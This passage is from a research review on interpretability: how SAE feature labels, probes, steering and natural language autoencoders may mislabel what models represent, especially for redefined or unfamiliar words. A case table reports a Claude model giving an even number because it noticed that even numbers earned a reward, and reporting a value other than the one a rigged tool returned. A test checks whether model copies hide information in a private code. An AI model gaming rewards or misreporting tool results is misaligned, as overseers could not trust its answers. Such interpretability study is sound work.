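Unrelated words on a grid are an easy case, because the model has little existing arrangement of them to compete with the new one. Park and colleagues also tested the days of the week, which Llama already represents in a circle. They placed the days around a ring in a scrambled order and generated text from it. The days kept their normal order in the two directions along which the activations varied most, and the scrambled order appeared only in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still followed the scrambled order well, even though the most prominent part of the activation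 represented the normal order, which the task did not need.

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) reports similar competition when a prompt gives a familiar word a temporary meaning. In one example, the prompt links "doctor" to "forest", and the usual association, "hospital", competes as a wrong answer. A comparison prompt replaces "doctor" with a word that has weak associations. Transplanting activations between the two prompts closed nearly all of the performance gap when the transplant covered both the defined word and "forest" in the definition, as well as the later use of the defined word. This suggests that examining features only at the later use could miss part of what determines the answer.

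Explicit corrections don't remove old information either. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) describes 200 items like "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The control also mentioned Thursday, but as the day of a dinner. Compared with the control, the withdrawn statement raised the odds of "Thursday" against "Monday" by a factor of 1.8 to 10 in eight of nine models (0.6 to 2.3 nats, the natural logarithm of that factor). Monday could still be the more likely answer. In six models, the effect persisted even when the answer could not draw directly on the withdrawn statement, because later positions, including the correction itself, had already picked up the old value. A sentence that redefines "ledger" might pass on the word's old meaning in the same way.

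We can't determine from the model's output what has happened inside it. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) points out that a model that completes sentences according to a new definition may have changed its interpretation of the word or only its choice of words.

### When the direction changes

In all these experiments, the activation at a word either changes or stays the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found something more troubling. A direction that tracked one thing at the start of a conversation tracked something close to its opposite by the end.

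They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They gave it yes-or-no questions with the answer already filled in, and trained a linear probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones using the activation at "yes" or "no". If φ is the probe's score, a⁺ the correct answer to question q and a⁻ the incorrect one, then:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

A question whose correct answer scores 3 and whose incorrect answer scores −2 adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes those scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3, and the probe now scores the incorrect answer as more factual.

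A short prompt announcing "opposite day", with two examples of reversed answers, made the margin negative. But the probe may have learned to recognise the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore included opposite-day questions in the training data, so that the probe had to distinguish true answers from false ones whether or not the prompt announced opposite day.

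This more robust direction also flipped. In one test, researchers replayed a conversation about chakras in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for questions about chakras became negative, while the margin for basic science questions hardly changed. A conversation about machine consciousness had a similar effect. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth with each turn. Science fiction stories had much less effect, and the direction changed little in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma.

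Steering could also go wrong. Lampinen and colleagues found a related direction in the activation just before the answer, and pushing the activation along it made the model more likely to say "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same push made "no" more likely. It still worked as intended after the consciousness conversation, so a successful test in one long conversation doesn't guarantee success in another.

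They warn that researchers usually interpret SAEs by assuming a feature keeps the same meaning throughout a text, and that their results give reason to doubt this. They are extrapolating from probes to SAEs. They also used only a few conversations and concepts, and could not establish whether the model relies on the directions they measured after the answer.

Another reading is that the direction tracked "what this character would assert" all along, and "factual" was the wrong name for it. This would fit Lampinen and colleagues' suggestion that the model was playing whatever role the conversation called for. A better description would then fix the label, but if the direction's meaning really changes, no single description will fit every conversation.

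### Do SAE features follow the new sense?

Kharlapenko et al., Park et al. and Lepori et al. studied averaged activations, and Lampinen et al. used linear probes. None of them studied SAE features. The addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fired on "bar" only when the code defined it as a function that adds. This shows that some features do follow a definition, but other evidence is less encouraging.

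In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) repeated the grid task on Gemma 2 2B, this time using SAEs. The grid was visible in the raw activations, but the SAE features reflected it only partly, so their labels could not have described all the structure that the context had created.

Lubana and colleagues trace the problem to the training loss, which adds up a separate term for each token. This amounts to assuming that the concepts at one position are independent of those at every other. In real activations, the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance at a position. An SAE can still detect context, because the activation contains it, but the loss doesn't reward features for representing how the context develops. Lubana and colleagues propose a method that separates out the part of each activation predictable from earlier text. This part reproduced the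 grid clearly, though editing it changed the model's predictions in the expected way for only four of nine words.

They also tested sentences like "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. The SAE features grouped the words according to the misleading reading, with "man" as a noun. This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems, because the model computes its activation at "man" before it reaches "the boat", so noun features may describe that activation accurately. It does suggest that researchers studying a word that a prompt redefines should look at uses after the definition, since the definition can't affect earlier ones.

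SAEs do better with established senses. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested SAEs for GPT-2 small on 1,112 pairs of passages. Each pair shared a word, used in the same sense in half the pairs and in different senses in the rest. When "space" appeared in a passage about astronauts, its strongest feature promoted "flight" and "gravity". When it meant a gap between teeth, the strongest feature promoted "Layout" and "occupied". Features separated senses better from about the sixth of the model's 12 layers onwards, so an early layer is a poor place to look for a new meaning.

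But both senses of "space" are common, and by default the SAEs were trained on text from the same collection as the test text. An SAE is unlikely to have a feature for a sense a user has just invented in a prompt.

Features may also keep firing after they stop being relevant. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an SAE applied to four unrelated texts joined together, including a biology question and a letter by Charles Darwin. Some features that became active in one text kept firing in the next. That SAE's features vary unusually smoothly from token to token, so its design may explain some of the carry-over. Even a feature that fires on relevant text may not have the same effect each time. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same active features in many contexts and found that few had a consistent effect on the output.

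Nobody seems to have redefined a word in a prompt and tracked how its SAE features change. The weekday experiment suggests what might happen. Suppose the activation for "ledger" normally has a strength of 5 in the direction for account books. After the user redefines the word, the activation has a strength of 4 in that direction and 3 in a perpendicular direction for forbidden actions. If the dictionary has a feature for account books but none close to the second direction, the researcher sees only the label "account books". That label correctly describes the feature and the largest part of the activation. But if the smaller part determines the model's behavior, the label describes a meaning that the model no longer uses.

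A researcher could detect the change by running the same sentence with and without the definition. With the definition, the account-book feature would fall from 5 to 4, and the squared reconstruction error would rise by 3² = 9. These differences would show that the definition had altered the activation in a way the labels don't describe, but they wouldn't show what the new part means.

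## Which tests on the model can check a label independently?

A researcher who doubts a label for "ledger" can treat it as a hypothesis and test it on the model. They can write new text to see whether the feature fires, or change the feature's strength to see what the model does. An explainer's misreading of the word can't change the results, although somebody still has to interpret them.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are well suited to proposing hypotheses. They were responding to discouraging results on tasks where someone names the concept in advance. Across 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used Gemma 2 9B's activations directly. Prompting and fine-tuning beat SAEs at making a model bring up a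 chosen concept. SAEs have done better when researchers were looking for an unknown concept, such as what draws readers to a headline.

Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have specified it beforehand, even if it is perfectly familiar once named. "Limits set by the user" is one example. An unfamiliar word may therefore not be the ideal case it appears to be. A concept that people lack altogether is harder to label, because an SAE might have a feature for it that no ordinary label would fit. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as models overtake people. They cite chess concepts that researchers extracted from the program AlphaZero and taught to four top grandmasters.

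The argument is also a reason to switch from the SAE to a linear probe once the label has supplied a concept to look for, such as "limits set by the user". A probe trained on ordinary sentences about such limits may detect the concept at "ledger" more reliably than an SAE feature would.

### The meaning without the word, and the word without the meaning

The most direct tests use the two kinds of passage missing from the "ledger" table. Templeton and colleagues ran such tests by hand for the Claude 3 Sonnet feature they first noticed on "rihgt", a misspelt variable name in a Python program.

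| Test text | Did the feature fire? | Label ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| The same bug in the languages C and Scheme | Yes | Bugs in Python |
| "turn rihgt" in street directions | No | Misspellings, or the string "rihgt" |
| Python code that divides 1 by 0 | Yes | Misspelt names in code |

The surviving label, "errors in code", also fits other passages the feature fired on, including array overflows, attempts to add text to a number and a claim that 1 equals 2. Templeton and colleagues don't claim that the feature fires on every error, and they suspect that other features represent other kinds of error.

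Translation is another way to keep a meaning and remove a word. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, without any English in brackets. In every language, the feature for the bridge had the highest average activation of any feature. Some of these languages spell the English name phonetically, so part of it survived, but Chinese and Vietnamese translate it.

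An invented word like "quendle" has no second sense, so it is harder to test the feature on the word without its meaning. If the feature fires on "She buttered the quendle", it may be a single-token feature, or the model may have applied the word's usual meaning even though it makes no sense there. If the meaning comes from the prompt, the researcher can change the definition, as Templeton and colleagues did when they made "bar" multiply instead of add. If the model learned the word in training, a new definition would have to compete with the old meaning, so passages about irreversible steps that don't contain "quendle" are more useful.

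### Having a language model write the tests

Writing such passages by hand is slow. In *SAGE*, GPT-5 writes them in a loop much like the one used by the agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne tested. It reads ten strongly activating passages and proposes four explanations, including at least one about what should not activate the feature. It then writes a test sentence for each explanation and uses the feature's activation on that sentence to accept, reject or revise the explanation.

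The main measure is generative accuracy, the share of sentences written from a label that activate the feature to more than half its highest strength in the ten examples. Averaged over four layers in each of three models, it was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for labels that GPT-5 wrote in a single pass using Neuronpedia's method. On existing text, the correlation between predicted and true activations was 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for the single-pass labels. The single-pass labels were evidently almost as good for predicting activations on existing text, but much worse for writing new text that activates the feature. SAGE had an advantage in generative accuracy because it had revised its labels using a similar test. The comparison also covered only ten features per layer.

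One of SAGE's cases closely resembles the problem with unfamiliar words. The single-pass label for a feature in the open model GPT-OSS-20B was about land-based habitats, ecosystems and animals. SAGE found that the feature responds to the word "terrestrial", and even to the fragment "restrial". The label described the word's meaning, but the feature apparently responds to its spelling.

The test can show either that a feature depends on a word's sense or that it doesn't. One feature in Gemma 2 2B fires on locks in computer code, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once, whether the code is in Python, C++ or Java. It did not fire on "He turned the lock on the door." Most of the other features in SAGE's appendix detect particular words or parts of words, such as "amnesty" and "apartheid". If the loop ended with "the word 'quendle'", the researcher would at least know not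 to read a meaning into the feature.

He and colleagues use similar feedback to train an explainer, SAEExplainer. It first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then proposes several labels for each new feature, and another model writes texts from each label. Training teaches the explainer to prefer the label whose texts activate the feature most over one whose texts activate it clearly less. They repeat this feedback step once with the improved explainer.

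SAEExplainer was tested on two layers in each of three models. Although it had been trained on this kind of test, only 27% to 58% of the texts written from its labels activated the feature strongly, by the same measure of generative accuracy. This was 3 to 9 percentage points better than the best of Neuronpedia's labels, including those by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The way SAEExplainer scores candidates during training has a drawback. If T is the set of texts written from a label and a_t is the feature's highest activation on text t, the label's score is:

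score = max a_t, over all t in T

When a label is scored by the highest activation across the test texts, a wrong label can score well because of a single text. Suppose a wrong label gives the writer a 10% chance of including the triggering word in each text. With ten texts, the chance that at least one contains the word is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, so the wrong label would often score well. Researchers should keep the word out of the test texts and average the activations instead of taking the highest.

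Texts written from a label also can't show what the label leaves out, a limitation EleutherAI noted in 2024. If a feature fires on both account books and permissions, the labels "account books" and "permissions" would each pass the test.

### Searching for counterexamples

A label is more convincing if it survives a serious attempt to refute it. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) looked for sentences that closely resemble a feature's examples but shouldn't activate it. These sentences refuted labels more effectively than earlier negative examples did, and automatic labels often turned out to be too broad.

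Ma, Liang and colleagues applied a much harsher test to supposed reasoning features. Earlier work had given that name to features that fire more on worked solutions than on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues took the 100 features with the largest differences in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. They found the tokens that activated each feature most, inserted a few of them into web text, and measured the effect:

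d = (average activation with the tokens − average activation without them) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how much activations vary from text to text. Between 45% and 90% of the features responded with a d of at least 0.2. That is a lenient threshold, especially because the researchers tried several ways of inserting the tokens and counted the strongest effect. In the 14 main combinations, the share of features with a large effect (a d of at least 0.8) ranged from 23% to 66%.

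Gemini 3 Pro then searched for counterexamples, in up to ten rounds, for 248 features that had not responded to the inserted tokens. It had to write non-reasoning text that activated the feature to more than half its maximum on reasoning text, and to paraphrase real reasoning so that the activation fell below a twentieth of that maximum. One example of the first kind is a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that opens with "Okay" and sounds like someone thinking aloud. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

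A control would make this result easier to interpret. If a feature with a well-established meaning, such as Sonnet's addition feature, also failed the same search, failing would be weaker evidence against a label. Ma, Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may represent reasoning across many features, none of which would pass alone. A model could represent the meaning of "ledger" in the same way.

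They also offer a theoretical reason why an SAE might represent a word better than its meaning. A word is the same token each time, so it can have one direction in the activations, whereas people can express a meaning in many ways, so its strength may be spread over many directions. In an idealised SAE with a perfect dictionary and directions at right angles, a sparsity penalty of λ reduces every strength by λ/2 and removes any strength below λ/2.

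Suppose the word and the meaning each have a total strength of 1, and λ is 0.4, which gives a cut-off of 0.2. The word's strength falls to 0.8. If the meaning is spread over four directions, the typical strength in each is 0.5, and about half of the total squared strength remains. If it is spread over 100 directions, the typical strength is 0.1, which is below the cut-off, and only about 1% remains. Real training is more complicated, but this gives some reason to expect a feature that fires on "ledger" to respond to the word.

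### What the feature does to the output

The tests so far are about when a feature fires. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, write labels from what a feature does to the model's output, which requires no activating examples. Their cheaper method calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary:

w = W_U LayerNorm(v)

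One method applies LayerNorm, the model's final rescaling step, to the feature's direction, then multiplies the result by the matrix that turns the final activation into scores for the next token. An explainer writes a label from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. A second method raises the feature's activation on 32 random passages and uses the tokens whose scores change most.

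One way to test a label is to raise the feature's activation while the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think", do the same with two random features, and have a judge model choose which of the three sets of texts fits the label. For one group of SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the judge chose correctly for 49.2% of labels from activating examples and 56.5% of labels from high-scoring tokens, compared with the third expected from guessing. Labels from examples were usually better at describing what activates a feature, and labels that combined both kinds of evidence did best overall. Paulo and colleagues found that a score based on output effects could account for features that example-based scores missed.

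The two kinds of label can differ even when both are accurate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them for 100 features where both had passed the input and output tests. The labels were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the output label was a more general version of the other. In another 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, and in 13% they had no clear connection. One feature fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war, a connection found in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Both labels can also be accurate for a feature that fires on passages about permission but promotes words about files.

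Output labels are also available for features with no stored examples, and an unfamiliar word might well activate such features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 features that had never fired in Neuronpedia's text and wrote prompts from the features' promoted tokens and output labels. These prompts activated 62% of the features in SAEs on the model's main activations, but only 9% of those in SAEs on the output of one component in each layer. In 73% of the successful cases, a prompt with a single ordinary token was enough. Such a short prompt is an unusual input, so it isn't clear that the same features would fire in a normal sentence.

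Templeton and colleagues used steering to test whether the code-error feature affects Sonnet's behaviour. When they gave Sonnet correct code and set the feature to three times its maximum activation, Sonnet made up an error message. When they gave it code containing the misspelling "rihgt" and set the feature to minus five times its maximum, Sonnet gave the answer that the corrected code would have produced. With an extra input marker at the end of the prompt, Sonnet rewrote the function without the misspelling, though this depended on the details of the prompt. These effects were new evidence for the label, which they had based only on when the feature fires.

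### When the promoted token is the unfamiliar word

Labels based on a feature's output effects can also be circular. If a feature makes the model more likely to write "ledger", the list of promoted tokens begins with "ledger", and the explainer again writes "financial records". Steering may then seem to confirm the label, because the steered texts are full of "ledger" and the judge also takes the word in its ordinary sense. For an invented string such as "quendle", which is probably not a single token, the list might contain only fragments such as "qu". Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can describe only what tokens in the model's vocabulary can express.

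The researcher can delete the word and its fragments from the list and ask for a new label. Remaining tokens such as "allowed", "permission" and "forbidden" would support the reading about limits, while "invoice" and "debit" would support the ordinary sense. If the remaining tokens have nothing in common, the feature may do little except promote the word.

An even better test is to measure what the model does. The researcher could block the model from writing "ledger", raise the feature's activation, and count how often the model asks before deleting files. Templeton and colleagues had this kind of evidence for the addition feature. The model answered 3 instead of 2, which shows that its calculation changed, and no one has to interpret a word to see that.

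Steering can still mislead. Ma, Liang and colleagues point out that raising a feature for "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often and change its style, even if the feature has nothing to do with reconsidering an answer. They steered Gemma 3 12B with three of the supposed reasoning features, adding each at twice its maximum activation. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. Two of these results are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the steered model may often have failed to give a usable answer, and we can learn little from such a drop about what the features represent.

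Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with nearly random directions could edit facts about as well as normal SAEs. Successful steering can therefore support a claim about what a direction does to the output, but it is weak evidence that the direction is one of the model's own units.

Researchers can also remove a feature to test whether the model needs it. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera compares the model's behaviour with and without a feature on one text after another, and keeps a running measure of the evidence called an e-value. If the feature makes no difference, the e-value has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however many texts the researcher tries. This would help someone who keeps finding new passages with "ledger" and wants to stop when the result looks clear. But the test doesn't check the label, and a feature the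 model needs can still have the wrong one.

### Words with a known meaning

Nobody knows the right answer for "vantage", so we can't measure how often labels are correct. The tokens that Hewitt and colleagues added to Gemma offer a way around this problem. The researchers trained only each new token's embedding, on replies with a chosen property, so they knew what the token was supposed to mean before anyone tried to interpret it. The replies for each token had one of seven properties: they were long, short, single-sentence, flattering, incorrect, full of the word "like", or refusals to answer. Each token had 2,100 training examples.

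The model does not always learn a token's intended meaning. Six of the seven tokens closed 95% to 105% of the gap between Gemma's normal replies and the training replies, but the token for long answers closed only 36%. A study of labels would have to leave out such a token or judge its labels against what the token actually does.

Each new token's embedding started as a copy of the embedding for "accurate" or "single", and the synonyms Gemma gave for the tokens look like synonyms for those starting words. For the token that made Gemma overuse "like", they included "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". For the token for short answers, they included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". Replacing the "like" token with one of its synonyms closed at most 5% of the gap, so the list didn't capture what the token had learned. Some features might similarly respond to what remains of the starting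 word, and their labels might then contain the same mistake.

Gemma's longer descriptions usually worked much better as replacements, which shows that they had a similar effect but not that they were right. The description of the token for incorrect answers closed 127% of the gap, more than the token itself. Yet much of that description was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters. Such replies would count as incorrect, but they differ from a clear answer that is false.

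These tokens could be used to measure label accuracy on novel terms directly, but nobody seems to have done this. Hewitt and colleagues tested the model's own descriptions, not feature labels. The experiment could use the published SAEs for the same 4-billion-parameter Gemma model that Ma, Liang and colleagues included in their study. These SAEs should still work because adding a token leaves the model's other weights unchanged.

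A researcher could run sentences with a trained token through the model, find the features that fire on it, and collect three labels for each feature. The first would be the stored label, whose examples can't contain the token. The second would come from new passages that do contain it, and the third from the same passages with the token blanked out. A judge who saw only a label would choose the token's intended meaning from a list of ten. If the judge chose correctly for 20% of the second labels and 45% of the third, letting the explainer see the word would have lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points.

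The researcher could also choose how the token is spelled in the text shown to the explainer. If the explainer saw "ledger" while the model received the trained embedding, the experiment would measure how often a familiar spelling misleads the explainer.

Subjects such as islands or payments would probably suit this experiment better than brevity, because SAEs are more likely to have features for them with independent examples. Hewitt and colleagues trained tokens for five such concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for controlling language models. The islands token scored 1.89 out of 2, and a prompt that described the concept in words scored 1.92. They also trained a token for replies to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference reply, and 67% of Gemma's replies to that token met this criterion. English has no word for that property, so the token would test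 how well explainers describe a concept they can't simply name.

A dozen words would not be enough, though. A researcher needs about 90 words per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 70% accuracy at the usual 5% significance level. AxBench has 500 concepts, which would supply enough meanings.

Hewitt and colleagues noticed that training the embeddings could make them unusually long, which might produce activations unlike those the SAE learned from. They had some success with a penalty that kept the length near 1. A researcher could use the same penalty and check that the SAE's reconstruction error at the token is normal. The results might still not apply to a word like "vantage", which o3 acquired during reinforcement learning rather than from a few thousand examples of a chosen property.

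## Do methods that turn activations into text avoid the problem?

An explainer misreads "ledger" because the word is in the passages it has to label. A verbalizer instead receives a feature's direction, or a whole activation, and turns those numbers into words. Because it works without passages, it avoids the most obvious source of circularity. But it still has to learn which words go with which numbers, and a guess about an unfamiliar word can influence what it learns.

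### A verbalizer trained on labels

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, built verbalizers for SAE features in Google's Gemma 3 models. The model reads a fixed prompt that asks it to complete the sentence "The target concept is:". At one layer, the researchers add the feature's direction v to the activations h at the last four tokens of the prompt:

h′ = h + αn v/‖v‖

Here n is the average length of those activations and α is 0.2, so the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation. The researchers then fine-tuned the layers above that point to complete the sentence with each feature's known label. The best verbalizer, which used the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, agreed with the existing labels for 52%, 56% and 81% of the features in three test sets. Without fine-tuning, agreement was below 3%.

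The known labels came from Neuronpedia, where an explainer had written them from passages that strongly activated each feature. Meng and colleagues checked 200 of these features by hand. In 155 cases the passages had no clear pattern, and in 22 of the other 45 the label was wrong. Meng and colleagues therefore used a judge model to keep only labels that were specific and fitted a consistent set of passages.

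Such a filter would let many circular labels through, because the judge can misread "ledger" just as the explainer did. The judge is instructed to consider what the marked word means in context, which would help where the context is informative. But few of the training labels are likely to concern a familiar word in a strange sense, so the verbalizer gets almost no training in departing from a word's ordinary meaning and would probably label the "ledger" feature "financial records" too.

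A verbalizer might also just return the word the feature fires on. Neuronpedia labeled one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the verbalizer labeled it "forever", the word on which the feature fired most strongly every time. Meng and colleagues selected this example, but it shows that a verbalizer's label can be closer to the token than the kind of label the verbalizer learned from. If the word is unfamiliar, a label such as "ledger" would be accurate but wouldn't help the reader understand the word.

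The same verbalizer also worked on a second dictionary it had not trained on, with about 65,000 features instead of 262,000. Agreement was 64%, 66% and 57% on the corresponding test sets, so the verbalizer had not simply memorised the first dictionary. However, both dictionaries belong to the same SAE family and cover the same layer of the same model. Leask and colleagues found that GPT-2 dictionaries of different sizes share many similar directions, so some features in the second dictionary may be near copies of features from training. The reference labels also came from examples. This transfer saves researchers from labelling a new dictionary, but it doesn't test whether the verbalizer can describe a meaning that the old labels never covered.

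### Scoring a description by rebuilding the activation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns activations into text without labels or a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues made one from two copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes four or five short snippets about it. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation and tries to rebuild the activation from the snippets.

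Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check a description against the truth. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, the announcement of the method, gives this as the reason for a substitute: a description counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. If h is the activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, the score is:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

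A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect.

Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 reads text snippets and lists what a language model would be representing at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. After this stage, the reconstructions explain about 0.3 or 0.4 of the variance. In the second stage, the verbalizer writes its own descriptions and the reconstructor learns from them. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close, and the verbalizer is penalized for drifting too far from its earlier writing style. The finished NLAs explain 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

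The first stage helps keep the descriptions readable. In some early runs without it, they turned into garbled text while the variance explained kept rising. But this stage can also introduce another model's guess, because Claude has to interpret any odd words in the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to study Claude Opus 4.6 and followed up the descriptions with other evidence.

| What the model did | What the descriptions suggested | Further evidence |
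|---|---|---|
| Ended a couplet with "rabbit" | It had planned the rhyme by the end of the first line | Changing the description to be about a mouse, then steering with the difference, changed the rhyme about half the time |
| Answered an English prompt in Russian | It took the user for a native Russian speaker | Training data contained translated prompts with untranslated replies |
| Reported 491 when a rigged tool returned 492 | It relied on an answer it had already worked out | A graph of how SAE features affected the output showed the same thing |
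| Gave an even number when asked for an odd one | It had noticed that even numbers earned a reward | Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, then steering, made odd answers more common |

The Russian case is the most convincing because the faulty data existed whether or not anyone had read the descriptions. The two steering tests are less independent because they use the NLA's own reconstructor to build the steering vector, though the result still comes from the model's behaviour. All four cases involve concepts with ordinary names, so they show that an NLA can reveal when a familiar concept is present, but not how it would describe a concept that has no familiar name.

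### A description that repeats the word

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly. They imagine a description with two parts, one listing apologetic words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry", and the other explaining that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. Deleting the second part, or replacing it with something false, would then change the score only to the extent that the edit changed the reconstruction.

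The objection is especially serious for an unfamiliar word that the model learned in training. Suppose the passage is "Emptying the archive is a quendle, so I'll ask first", and the description of the activation at "quendle" is just the word itself. The reconstructor started as a copy of the same model, so it may also have learned what "quendle" means and be able to supply the meaning itself. The description could then score well without explaining anything. Adding "a step that can't be undone" would raise the reward only slightly, and adding "a routine step" might not lower it much.

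NLAs are also likely to repeat the word. The instructions for Claude's summaries required the last item to describe the very end of the text. In the rhyme example, the verbalizer's last snippet still begins by naming a final token, although that token, "rabbit", had not yet appeared in the text. We should therefore expect a description of the activation at "quendle" to quote "quendle" or something like it.

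An NLA may be more useful for names defined only in the prompt than for words like o3's "vantage", which the model learned in training. The reconstructor doesn't receive the prompt, so it can't infer from the word "Marlow" alone that Marlow is a spreadsheet. If the activation contains that definition, the verbalizer has to mention it for the reconstructor to rebuild that part of the activation. This prediction follows from how NLAs work, but nobody seems to have tested it.

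A researcher could measure the problem by giving the reconstructor the word alone, the explanation alone and both together. If the reconstructor can rebuild much of the activation from "a step that can't be undone" without "quendle", the explanation carries information of its own. The reconstructor was relying mostly on the word if the score drops sharply without it.

### Replies to the objection

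Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise that their training objective doesn't require descriptions to be faithful, so they treat descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means. They also have evidence that the descriptions' content matters. In the reward experiment, they changed only "reward" to "penalty", and the model switched from even numbers to odd ones. The edit contained no odd numbers for steering to promote, so they conclude that the description captured something the model believed before it chose.

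Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited word pointed to a state that affects the choice, but reply that the steering established this, not the reconstruction score. The state could also be something other than a belief, such as a representation of the instructions, which would respond to steering in the same way.

Another defence is that when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. This suggests that the reconstruction score favours true claims to some extent. But they tested only claims about the input text, and the pattern was noisy. Deleting a false claim related to the text also did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld think this suggests that the score rewards closeness to the text, and that true claims do well because they are usually closest.

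The researchers also tested whether the two copies were communicating in a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their snippets or translating them into French lowered the variance explained only slightly, so the text's ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information. This is good evidence for familiar concepts, but a French translation would presumably leave "quendle" unchanged, and the reconstructor could still rely on it.

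Šekrst and Geld propose a test that suits unfamiliar words. The researcher edits one claim in the description and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support that claim. If it does, the researcher steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. For "quendle", the researcher could change "can't be undone" to "routine" and count how often the model still asks before emptying an archive.

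### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split descriptions into separate claims and had a judge model compare each claim with the source text. In the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released, the text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. The descriptions were still informative enough that a model given only the description could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

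In one of their examples, the source text gives the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer's description correctly conveys that somebody's real name is coming, but offers "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". If the verbalizer made this kind of mistake with an unfamiliar word, a researcher would notice at once, because the correct string is in the passage. They couldn't check an invented meaning this way.

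Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. These rules are sensible for checking what a passage is about, but they are weaker for an unfamiliar word, since a verbalizer that wrongly describes "ledger" as an account book could repeat the mistake at every token.

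The two groups disagree about whether more training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate in Claude models, whereas Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and saw the rate rise as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the score, which depends on a single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, so the best guess is the average, zero. A description that rules out north and south is true and useful, but the average of east and west is still zero, so the score does not improve. A vague but correct hint about a word's meaning could go unrewarded for the same reason.

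Their alternative, Flow-NLA, trains the reconstructor to represent all the activations that fit a description. On the three models, 61% to 73% of its claims still had no support in the text, a clear improvement on the 78% to 84% for their standard NLAs.

An explanation marked "unsupported" can still be right about the model. The sentence about emptying the archive never states that a quendle can't be undone, so a judge could mark the correct explanation as unsupported. A description that only repeated "quendle" would pass. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by rewarding statements that a judge could verify and penalising those it could refute. They did this only at the end of training, because doing it throughout made descriptions vague and hedged. Such a reward can't help much with claims about what an unfamiliar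 word means to the model, because the judge can neither verify nor refute them from the passage.

### Text inversion and secret words

A verbalizer might also reconstruct the input text and describe that, which researchers call text inversion. For "quendle", the researcher would get back a version of the passage they already had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found word-for-word quotes from the input in some descriptions. They point out that an NLA can't copy everything, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and many activations come from longer texts. That limit wouldn't stop it from repeating a single word such as "quendle".

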